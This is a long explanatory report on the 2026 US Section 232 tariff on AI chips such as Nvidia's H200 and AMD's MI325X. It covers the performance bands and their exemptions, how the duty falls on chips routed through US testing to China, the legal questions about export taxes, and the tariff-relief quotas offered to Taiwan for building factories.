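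Outsiders have had little evidence to settle the point. Commerce had not released its report when White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* described the new duty in January 2026. The department has no deadline for publishing the report, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. The president did summarise the findings in Proclamation 11002, which imposed the tariff.

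### What Commerce found

According to the summary in the Federal Register, the United States uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips but "fully manufactures" only about 10 percent of the chips it requires. The summary does not define "fully", but the natural reading is that every main step, including packaging, takes place in the country.

The two numbers imply that the chips the United States makes from start to finish for its own use are about 2.5 percent of the world total, much less than the 12 percent of world manufacturing capacity that CSIS attributes to American factories. Part of the gap is probably chips that are made in American factories but packaged in Asia. The comparison is rough because American factories also sell to foreign customers and the two sources may use different measures (units, value or capacity).

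The investigation also found that the military needs chips for radar, electronic warfare and missile guidance, sometimes in specialised versions that survive extreme conditions. All 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure use chips too, for example to control nuclear reactors and run pacemakers. Commerce concluded that the US has too little chipmaking capacity for projected defence needs and a growing commercial industry, and makes too few of certain chipmaking tools, such as those for lithography (printing circuits) and etching.

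The summary does not give the number of chips the armed forces need, or how many of them US factories could already supply. Both figures matter because military demand might be small enough for a few domestic factories to meet. But Section 232 also lets the secretary consider the wider economy, where it is easier to argue that imports pose a threat. If imports from Asia stopped, American companies would have no domestic source for most of the chips they use.

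### A threat that depends on the buyer's plans

Commerce separately found that importing AI chips in current quantities and circumstances threatens national security when the imports do "not contribute to the buildout of the United States technology supply chain". Whether a chip counts as a threat therefore depends on its intended use. For example, the finding would treat an H200 from Taiwan as a threat if it were imported for a brief test in an American laboratory before going to a customer abroad, but not if it were imported for use in a data centre in Virginia.

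This is hard to reconcile with the worry about dependence, because the tariff exempts the chip in Virginia, which adds to American reliance on Taiwan, and taxes the chip that passes through, which does not. The tariff also gives nobody much reason to build an American factory, although the president claims in the proclamation that it will encourage domestic manufacturing. A data-centre owner who pays no duty on Taiwanese chips would not save any by buying American ones.

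The administration can reasonably defend the exemption because American factories cannot yet supply finished AI chips in quantity, so taxing chips for domestic use would make data centres more expensive without giving their owners an alternative. The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* points out that chip factories take years to build, while companies are building the data centres now. One could also argue that chips for foreign customers use up scarce packaging and memory, so taxing them leaves more for Americans. Neither argument shows how the tariff itself would bring production home, and for that the administration has to rely on the threat of phase two.

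The phrase "technology supply chain" is also broad. The president's exemptions extend to gaming computers, and it is difficult to see how a Taiwanese chip in one helps build an American supply chain. The condition seems written to fit a tariff whose purpose was already settled. Law firms read that purpose as taking a share of permitted sales to China, since H200s and similar chips must go through the United States for testing before export. Wilson Sonsini describes the duty as a way for the government to get "a cut", and Cassidy Levy Kent says this would be a novel use of Section 232.

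A company could challenge the tariff by arguing that taxing chips in transit does nothing to remove the threat Commerce found. That argument is about the limits of the president's power, so it might do better in court than an attack on the evidence. But the companies most likely to owe the duty also need export licences from the Commerce Department, which gives them a strong reason not to sue. They may also have less duty to contest, since Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

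### Which goods owe the duty

The 25 percent duty applies to an import that falls under one of three tariff codes and is or contains a chip within one of two performance bands, unless the importer can claim an exemption.

The tariff's codes are 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, which cover computer processing units and computer parts. Gastelum (2026), writing for the customs broker Joffroy in *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, points out that they do not include the code for integrated circuits. The so-called chip tariff therefore does not apply to chips imported under that code, but it does apply to the boards, modules and servers in which most AI chips arrive.

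The 25 percent tariff applies to the value of the whole article, so an importer who owes it on a server full of H200s also pays it on the case, the power supplies and other components. This avoids the valuation disputes that followed the metal tariffs. Free-trade agreements provide no exemption, so importers also owe the duty on such servers from Mexico. Goods subject to this duty are exempt from the other Section 232 tariffs, such as those on steel and aluminium.

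### Working out the performance bands

The annex to the proclamation measures a chip in two ways. One is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed that the United States also uses in its export controls. The other is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can exchange data with its memory, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). A chip is within a band only if both numbers are:

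- **H200 band:** TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 GB/s.
- **MI325X band:** TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 GB/s.

The annex does not name the chips, but the White House fact sheet does, according to Cassidy Levy Kent. The MI325X is AMD's rival to the H200.

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

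MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers conventionally count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Their datasheets already include the doubling, so multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length (the size of the numbers being multiplied) gives the same result.

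The annex uses a chip's speed without sparsity, a feature that lets some chips skip zeros in suitable calculations. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed with sparsity, so their figures have to be adjusted. Nvidia lists the H200's SXM version, the module that goes into large AI servers, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity. Without sparsity the speed is half that, 989.5 trillion, and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same. Where the results differ, the highest one counts. The memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s, which puts this version of the H200 inside its band.

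The MI325X only just qualifies. AMD gives its bandwidth as 6,000 GB/s, and EvoKernel's *AMD Instinct MI325X*, an unofficial specification page, lists AMD's claimed speed as 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes the TPP 20,912. If AMD cut the claimed speed by just over half a percent, to a rounded 2,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the TPP would be exactly 20,800 and the chip would fall outside the band.

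The same arithmetic gives these results for other chips:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within a band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 NVL | 835.5 | 13,368 | 4,800 | No, TPP too low |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No, memory too slow |
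| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No, both too low |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both too high |

The H100 has the same computing speed as the H200, and Nvidia's datasheet shows that it falls outside the band only because its memory is slower. The H20 is a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under earlier export limits, and its row uses commonly quoted specifications. The B200's speed comes from an online comparison by the-dsvolk. The comparison labels the figure as including sparsity but gives the H100's speed without sparsity in the same row, so the table treats the label as a mistake. If the label were right, the B200's TPP would be 18,000, which is between the bands, but its bandwidth would still exclude it. AMD's *A New Standard in AI Performance* gives that bandwidth as 8,000 GB/s.

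The fact sheet names the H200 as a target. But going by Nvidia's published figures, the H200 NVL, a version of the chip on a plug-in card, is too slow to fall within the band, so an importer would owe no tariff on it.

The bands have upper limits, so the tariff leaves out the most powerful chips. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) says the data-centre exemption is why $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 without meaningfully paying the duty. But a server full of Blackwell chips falls outside both bands, so its importer would owe nothing even if the president abolished the exemption and changed nothing else. The exemption would be worth far more to importers if he widened the bands.

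### The exemptions

A chip inside the bands still enters free of the duty if it is for one of seven uses in the United States:

- a data centre, if it meets the size requirement described below;
- repairs or replacements;
- research and development, including work on prototypes and new processes;
- use by a startup;
- consumer electronics outside data centres, including gaming, workstations and cars;
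- civilian industry outside data centres, such as factory robots;
- the public sector.

The secretary of commerce can add any other use that he thinks strengthens the American technology supply chain or the domestic manufacture of products containing chips.

Some of these categories are broader than they sound. A "startup" here means an emerging growth company under securities law, which is one with annual revenue below $1 billion, according to *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* by the law firm Perkins Coie. The firm calls some of the categories vague and expects that importers may need further guidance.

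The data-centre exemption covers only a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of "new load" dedicated to training or running AI, to simulation, or to generating synthetic data. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100 megawatts would power at most about 143,000 of them, and fewer after allowing for cooling and other equipment. Few organisations build on that scale. A large bank that put H200s in a 20-megawatt data centre to answer customers' questions would apparently have to pay the tariff. So would a cloud company with several 60-megawatt sites, because the test applies to each facility separately.

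The wording is also unclear about existing buildings. An owner who replaces old servers with H200s in a 150-megawatt data centre may not be adding new load. The definition sets no conditions on who owns the facility or who rents its computers, so a chip qualifies whether its eventual user is in Texas or overseas.

### Closing the exits

Importers can normally claim a refund, called drawback, of the duty on goods they later export. The president ruled this out for the chip tariff. Otherwise, a company could pay 25 percent when chips arrived for testing and claim most of it back when they left.

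He also restricted the use of foreign-trade zones, which are sites inside the United States where companies can store or process imports before paying duty. Covered products must enter a zone under "privileged foreign status", which fixes their tariff classification on entry. A company therefore cannot avoid the tariff by using a zone to build covered boards into a machine with a different classification and a lower duty.

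The duty applies when goods enter the country "for consumption", the customs term for entering American commerce. Goods exported directly from a zone normally don't enter for consumption. On the text alone, a company might therefore be able to test chips inside a zone and export them without paying the duty, unless its export licence or later guidance prevents it.

### How importers prove end use

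The tariff depends on what the importer intends to do with a chip, which customs officers cannot determine by inspecting it. The customs agency (CBP) issued filing guidance in January 2026, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, which lists a separate tariff number for each exemption. The importer enters the number that applies, and the guidance does not explain how to prove the claim. White & Case contrasts this with duty relief for farm machinery, where importers must keep and submit documents showing the actual use.

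Claiming an exemption can require very little paperwork. Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), a form that one customs broker gives its clients, has spaces for a description of the goods, a product number, the exemption number and a signature. A single declaration can cover a year of shipments. It has no space for the data centre's address, its power demand or the chips' serial numbers.

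To be safe, Gastelum recommends that importers also keep a statement signed before the goods arrive by the person who decides how the company will use them, with enough detail about the shipment to satisfy an official request for information. She warns that this person is almost never the one who files the customs papers. The proclamation also lets the secretary introduce formal end-use certificates by publishing a notice. According to Gastelum, the rate and the tariff numbers had not changed as of early August 2026.

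Even if every importer filed correctly, the filings would give only limited information about AI chips. Every importer using the three codes has to declare whether the duty applies, so customs collects a record for each shipment. But goods outside the bands all share one number, 9903.79.02, which doesn't distinguish a rack of Blackwell chips from an ordinary computer part. If an importer claims the data-centre exemption, the record shows how the importer planned to use the chips, but the guidance has no procedure for checking a year later that they are still in the data centre.

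### The review of the data-centre exemption

The secretary's update on the market for data-centre chips was due on 1 July 2026 and was meant to help the president decide whether to change the tariff. The Next Web reported in late August that Commerce had not published it. But the order only required the secretary to inform the president, so he may have delivered it privately and on time.

Reports that month suggested the administration was considering a much wider tariff. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a claim that officials might scrap the data-centre exemption. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the policy in preparation "targeted" and said companies producing in the United States would not pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). His description fits either keeping the exemption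 or replacing it with relief for companies that build American factories.

The exemption was still under review on 23 October, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association whose members include companies that would pay a wider tariff, wants the administration to drop the 100-megawatt minimum and apply the same exemption to any new Section 301 tariffs. UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reports from Taiwan that in late November the administration proposed another round of Section 301 tariffs, which left out AI servers and chips. Taiwan's cabinet said at the time that Washington had not yet announced a rate for the broader Section 232 tariff on chips.

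## Why does a US import tariff fall mainly on chips bound for China?

The 25 percent tariff exempts almost every American use of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X, so most of the chips still subject to it are bound for other countries, which in practice means China. An export rule that took effect on the same day as the tariff, 15 January 2026, lets Chinese companies buy these chips if a laboratory in the United States tests them first. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the seller has to import them for the test and owes the tariff when they arrive. This account is current to 18 November 2026.

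### From a share of revenue to a customs duty

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed for that market, if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December he said Nvidia could also sell China the H200 if it paid 25 percent, and that AMD and Intel would get similar terms. He did not specify what the 25 percent would apply to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

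The first deal had an obvious legal problem, because the Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from ..." The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, argued that taking 15 percent of export sales was such a tax, and that calling it a deal did not make it constitutional.

The Constitution does allow taxes on imports, so the administration chose to tax the chips on their way into the country. The White House explained in December that the H200s would undergo a "security review" in the United States and that the government would collect its 25 percent as a tariff when they arrived from Taiwan. heise online's *AI Chips for China*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, described the review as a way to open a loophole in the ban on export taxes.

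### How a chip gets from Taiwan to China

If a Chinese internet company orders 1,000 H200s, Nvidia needs a US licence to ship them from Taiwan, because American export controls also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal amount of US content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps a "presumption of denial" for shipments to China from outside the United States, meaning officials will normally refuse a licence. Only chips exported from the United States get case-by-case review.

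The importer brings the China-bound chips into the United States, declares them as covered goods and pays a 25 percent duty. No exemption applies, because each requires the chips to be used in the United States. A laboratory tests a sample, and the exporter sends the results to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The chips then leave under the export licence, and the importer cannot claim the duty back.

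Testing the chips inside a foreign-trade zone would probably not avoid the duty. The rule requires testing in the "customs territory of the United States", and customs law generally treats the zones as outside that territory.

Importers might also avoid the duty by using provisions in chapter 98 of the tariff schedule, which let some goods enter temporarily, under bond and without duty, if they are imported solely for testing and then exported. The Federal Register text of the proclamation leaves these provisions available, but they probably do not cover commercial stock already promised to a foreign buyer. The Bureau could also refuse a licence to anyone who tried this, although a refusal for that reason would be good evidence that the duty is really a licence fee.

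The government may also receive less than 25 percent of what the Chinese buyer pays. Customs duty normally applies to the price paid in the sale that brings the goods into the country. As a hypothetical example, if Nvidia paid its contractors $10,000 for a module and later sold it to a Chinese company for $30,000, the duty could be closer to $2,500 than $7,500. Customs law adds the value of some design work to the import price, but not design work done in the United States, where Nvidia does much of its own.

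### What the licensing rule requires

The rule covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, whereas the tariff applies only within two narrow bands. By Nvidia's published figures, the H100 and the plug-in card version of the H200 are below both limits but outside the tariff's bands. An exporter could apparently send either to China by the same route without owing the 25 percent tariff, unless officials used their discretion to refuse the licence.

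Licensing depends on where the chips will be used as well as on their performance. The lenient policy applies to end users in China and Macau, but the Bureau still presumes denial of licences for a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere. Alibaba could therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai more easily than for the same chips in Malaysia.

The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. How much the capacity condition matters depends on which chips compete for the same production lines. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that H200 exports do not meaningfully compete with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin, because the two chips have distinct supply chains. H200 exports are more likely to compete with Blackwell, which uses the same generation of TSMC's process as the H200.

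The rule caps the volume of a chip shipped to China and Macau at 50 percent of the volume shipped to US customers. The introduction measures volume by shipments of the product, while the binding text measures it by total TPP, counting from the day the chip first went on sale to commercial customers in the United States. The two measures give the same answer for a single model because every unit has the same TPP. If US customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. Because the count is cumulative, a popular older chip starts with a large allowance, and a chip made only for China would have none.

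The rule requires these checks on customers:

- The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that no prohibited party will get remote access.
- The buyer describes how it screens its own customers and how it secures the site physically.
- The exporter lists any intended cloud customers with headquarters or a parent company in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or located there.
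- A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to anyone the application did not disclose, unless the Bureau permits it.

These conditions go well beyond what a customs officer would ask of an importer, but most of them depend on statements by the buyer that the exporter passes on. The Bureau promises to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts by any method it thinks appropriate. The rule does not schedule inspections in China or require the chips to report their location.

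### What the American laboratory tests

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It checks the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, and how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. That speed matters because large AI models run on many chips at once. The exporter names the laboratory, and the Bureau can disqualify it at any time.

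Every shipment needs a test, but not every chip. The laboratory may test a representative sample of its own choosing, and the rule does not set a sample size. If a fraction *p* of a large batch does not match its description, the chance of finding at least one such chip in a random sample of *n* is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a sample of 50, the laboratory would have a 92 percent chance of catching a batch in which 5 percent of the chips were wrong, but only a 39 percent chance if 1 percent were wrong. Testing a sample this size is adequate for confirming which model a company is selling, but it would be a poor way to find a few altered chips, and it does not produce a list of serial numbers.

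A laboratory in Taiwan could take the same measurements, so critics regard the requirement to test in the United States as a way to collect the duty. But American officials can supervise a domestic laboratory more easily, so the requirement also has some security value. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler also gave a commercial reason, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

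Sending the chips through the US may have put off some buyers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* relayed a report that Chinese officials feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the country.

### Is the duty a disguised export tax?

Johannes Fritz, whose foundation runs the trade monitor Global Trade Alert, thinks the tariff is in effect an export tax. *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* (Fritz, 2026) describes three measures that work together: an export ban that officials can relax, a test that forces chips bound for China through the United States, and a tariff when they arrive. He warns that a president could do the same with medicines or critical minerals.

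Supreme Court precedent gives challengers substantial support. The Court has read the Export Clause to forbid taxes that directly burden exporting, even when they do not fall on the goods themselves, and it struck down a tax on insurance for export voyages for this reason. The government can charge exporters a genuine user fee, but the fee has to match the service they receive. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court rejected a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbour. The chip duty is also a percentage of value, though testing a $40,000 chip need not cost twice as much as testing a $20,000 one.

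The government would reply that this is an ordinary import tariff, which applies before anyone exports anything. A general tax is constitutional even if exporters have to pay it. The Congressional Research Service points out that this tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the country, and would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China.

The strength of this reply depends partly on how many domestic buyers pay the tariff. Some probably do, such as a bank that installs H200s in a data centre below the 100-megawatt minimum. If customs records showed many such payments, the tariff would look much more like a general one. But American factories cannot yet supply finished H200s in quantity, so a seller cannot realistically avoid the duty by buying American. The taxed chips bound for China are in the country only because another part of the government requires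 it. I think a court that looked at how the tariff works in practice would find it hard to call it a general tax.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the administration is still charging such a fee and has only moved its collection from licensing to customs. Dong, a former litigator who now works for a legal advocacy group, cites Trump's remark that he wanted Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something" in return for the H20 licences.

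The government can answer that the licensing rule does not mention the 25 percent and that a different law authorises the tariff. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on fees, so the outcome is hard to predict. But the words "in connection with" are broad, and the ban would have little effect if an agency could avoid it by having another agency collect the money.

Challengers can also question whether the tariff "adjusts" imports, as Section 232 requires. Under the licensing rule, chips that would have gone straight from Taiwan to China enter the United States first, so the two measures together may increase imports. The government's best answer is that the tariff encourages companies to make chips in the United States for export.

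### Why nobody has tested it in court

The companies that pay the duty need the licences too much to sue. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware over the arrangement, but they asked for company records and did not ask the court to cancel it.

Dong suggests many other possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that could lose Chinese customers, and American buyers who face longer waits. Her theory is that the government granted the licences because of the payments, so anyone harmed by the licences can trace the harm to the unlawful condition. But cancelling the duty would not help these plaintiffs if the government kept granting licences, because they would face the same competition as before. States that tax Nvidia's profits avoid this problem because the duty itself reduces the profits they can tax, but they would have to prove that they lost revenue.

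### How many chips have gone this way

Sales started late and remained small by Nvidia's standards. According to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), the company hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock by mid-February 2026. By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips (probably 75,000 each), but Nvidia had delivered none.

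The first shipments appeared in Nvidia's August results. They made up less than 1 percent of $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026), so they were worth less than $890 million. In the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. That figure covers more than the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If the duty had applied to the full sale price of all these products, the government would have collected $600 million.

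On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason and, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's own limits on imports are one likely cause.

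CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia's reported sales for the two quarters total less than $3.3 billion, or under $5,500 for each chip in Hong Kong, yet an eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 on China's unofficial market in late 2025. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, the chips came through other sellers, or the estimate of 600,000 chips is too high. If that many did leave the United States under the January rule, the 50 percent cap implies that American customers had received at least 1.2 million.

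### What a regulator could learn from the route

The Bureau gets unusually good information about the chips that take this route. It learns who will operate them, which cloud customers will use them and how the buyer secures the site, and an independent laboratory confirms the model. Each export application must also give the number of units of that model shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States.

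But Chinese companies can get computing power in other ways. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is more than ten times the value of the licensed Hopper sales. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that the Bureau issued an interim rule on 16 November to restrict this. Smuggled chips and chips from Chinese designers do not pass through the American laboratory either.

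Customs entries could help with a different task, estimating how many H200-class chips are in the United States. Importers have had to declare these chips separately since January 2026, along with any exemption they claim. A regulator could combine those entries with export records:

change in domestic stock = imports + domestic production − exports − chips scrapped

The result would be rough. An entry describes the imported article, so a server with eight chips may appear as one machine, and the regulator might have to infer the number of chips from the value. If $3 billion of exempt imports contained chips worth between $25,000 and $35,000 each, the total could be about 86,000 to 120,000 chips. The entries also leave out H200s that arrived before 2026, although the sales totals in licence applications could fill part of that gap. The method works only for chips within the tariff's bands,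 which exclude Blackwell.

End-use claims would add little reliable information, because customs does not routinely check them after entry. A smuggler who brought H200s into the United States would want to claim a domestic use, to avoid both the duty and the questions that come with an export licence. The records would then overstate the American stock once those chips had left the country.

US law generally keeps individual customs entries and export licence applications confidential. A foreign government that wanted to check American chip numbers under an agreement could therefore see these records only if the US government chose to share them.

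## How is tariff relief exchanged for chip factories?

The 25 percent tariff of January 2026 exempts most American buyers, so it gives chipmakers little reason to build factories in the United States. The administration hopes to encourage them to build with phase two, a much broader chip tariff. Companies could get relief from it by investing in American production. As of 27 November 2026, the administration had promised Taiwan specific terms of relief but had not announced the tariff.

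### The recommended tariff and its offset

Phase two began as a recommendation in the commerce secretary's December 2025 report. According to the Federal Register text of the January proclamation, he proposed waiting until trade negotiations had ended and then taxing chips in general at a "significant" rate. The published summary gives no figure. Companies that invest in US chip production, or in certain parts of the supply chain, would pay less through a tariff offset. President Trump wrote only that he "may consider" significant tariffs and an offset, depending on how the negotiations went.

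A foundry might need four years to build an American factory, and a plain tariff would tax its imports all that time, before it has American chips to sell instead. SEMI (2026), an association of chipmakers and their suppliers, warned in January that companies cannot relocate parts of the supply chain "within a commercially viable timeframe". The offset is meant to solve this problem by letting a company that builds keep importing cheaply in the meantime, while a competitor that doesn't build pays the duty.

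The value of the relief is the volume of exempt imports multiplied by their price and by the tariff rate the company would otherwise have paid. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer made with the 3-nanometre process costs $20,000, so a 15 percent duty on it would be $3,000. The Next Web reported in late August that the administration had published no details of the offset, so the best guide to its design is the deal with Taiwan.

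### The agreement with Taiwan

The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on 15 January 2026, the day the narrow tariff took effect. The United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations, so the offices that serve as their unofficial embassies signed it. The official American summary is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, which gives these terms:

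- Taiwanese chip and technology companies will make at least $250 billion of new direct investments in American production of advanced chips, energy and AI.
- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion of credit guarantees, which are promises to repay lenders if a borrower cannot, to support further investment by Taiwanese companies.
- While a Taiwanese company is building a US chip factory, its duty-free quota is 2.5 times the capacity it plans to add, for as long as an "approved construction period" lasts. It pays a reduced Section 232 rate on anything above that.
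- Once the project is complete, the company may import 1.5 times its new US capacity without paying the duties.

Taiwan describes the credit guarantees differently. *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand* (Hammond-Chambers) reports that Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's lead negotiator, called the $250 billion a ceiling. If she is right, Taiwan could guarantee $50 billion and still meet its commitment. The US wording is now closer to hers: a May 2026 Federal Register notice, *Implementing Certain Tariff-Related Elements of a Trade and Security Agreement*, refers to credit lines of "up to" $250 billion and drops "at least" from the direct investment figure.

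Private companies fund the direct investment and decide whether and where to make it. Hammond-Chambers, a consultant who also leads the US-Taiwan Business Council, attributes about two-thirds of the sum to TSMC. That would be roughly $167 billion, close to the $165 billion TSMC had already announced for Arizona by March 2025. Much of the investment may therefore already have been planned, although a company may find a plan harder to abandon once its tariff relief depends on it.

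The two governments also seem to expect different results. Taiwan's economics ministry projects that the United States will have about 15 percent of the two places' combined capacity for chips below 5 nanometres in 2030, and 20 percent by 2036. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of moving 40 percent of chip capacity to the United States during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

A wider trade agreement followed on 12 February, but International Trade Insights (2026) notes that its text does not mention Section 232 tariffs. Only the accompanying summary, USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, confirms preferential treatment for Taiwan's chips and chipmaking equipment under the January MOU. The February deal did offer some help with construction. According to KPMG (2026), Taiwanese chip companies could ship materials, equipment and parts to their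 American plants free of the "reciprocal" tariffs, the country-by-country emergency tariffs. The Supreme Court struck down those tariffs eight days after the deal.

The chip promise survives that ruling because it concerns Section 232 duties. Some evidence also suggests that the United States will keep it. In May the government put other parts of the MOU into effect, capping Section 232 duties on Taiwanese car parts and wood products at 15 percent and removing metal duties from aircraft parts. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. formalizes tariff concessions for Taiwan under investment MOU* (2026) reports that Riley Walters of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, took this as a sign that the United States was honouring the deal. But chips and other information technology make up more than 70 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States, so the government would give up far more revenue by keeping its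 promise on chips than on wood products.

### Working out a quota

Suppose a Taiwanese foundry plans an American factory that can process 20,000 wafers a month, and its American customers need 50,000 a month. During construction, the foundry may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity duty-free, or 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month. When the factory opens, the import quota falls to 1.5 times capacity, or 30,000, but the factory adds 20,000 of its own, so the duty-free supply stays at 50,000.

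That holds only if the factory runs at full capacity, which new chip factories rarely do at first. It also matters whether the later quota is based on capacity or actual production. The Commerce Department refers to new production capacity, while The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* describes the quota as 1.5 times actual production. The table applies both readings to the same foundry, with a 15 percent duty on wafers worth $20,000 each.

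| Situation | US output per month | Duty-free imports | Wafers taxed | Monthly duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory under construction | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Open, at full capacity | 20,000 | 30,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Open, half full, quota based on capacity | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | $30 million |
| Open, half full, quota based on output | 10,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | $75 million |
| Unfinished, approval expired | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | $150 million |

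A quota based on output gives the company a strong reason to use its American factory fully, because each wafer it makes there lets it import one and a half duty-free. But it makes opening the factory risky, because once production starts, a foundry with slow early output would lose most of the duty-free imports it had during construction. A quota based on capacity avoids this problem, but it rewards a company even when half of its factory is idle.

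The published terms do not specify the unit either. Counting wafers would let a factory for cheap older chips earn the same quota as one for AI chips. Counting by value would favour companies that make expensive products. UDN reports that GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese company that makes blank wafers, can produce about 300,000 of them a month in the first phase of its new Texas plant. If officials treated blank wafers as chip capacity, that plant alone could justify duty-free imports of 450,000 wafers a month. Officials presumably wouldn't do this, but the rule excluding it still has to be written. Another Taiwanese company, UMC, is developing a 12-nanometre process with Intel, and it is unclear whether UMC could earn a quota from production in Intel's factories.

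Companies may settle some of these points in individual negotiations. In May, Cheng said that Taiwan's government would help companies negotiate "their individual tariff-exempt quotas and covered items", according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026). The multiples of 2.5 and 1.5 may be upper limits within which each company negotiates.

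If companies did get the full multiples, phase two might tax few of Taiwan's advanced chips. Under the ministry's projection for 2030, for every 100 wafers of combined capacity, Taiwanese companies could make 15 in the United States and import 22.5 duty-free, a total of 37.5. This is an overestimate because it counts the whole American share as new Taiwanese capacity, although Intel has factories too. The United States uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds, so quotas that large could cover its needs. Demand for AI chips might still exceed the quotas, since a few American companies buy most of the world's supply.

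### Promises to Europe, Japan and Korea

Other trading partners negotiated limits on the chip tariff before it existed. In a joint statement with the European Union in August 2025, the United States promised to cap tariffs on EU chips at 15 percent, including the ordinary duty. The promise does not depend on any particular company building a factory in the United States.

Japan obtained an assurance that the United States would not treat its chips worse than those of other countries. It also agreed to invest $550 billion in American industries, including semiconductors. Under the text published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, the US president can choose the investments from a committee's recommendations, and the investment period ends on 19 January 2029, the last full day of Trump's term.

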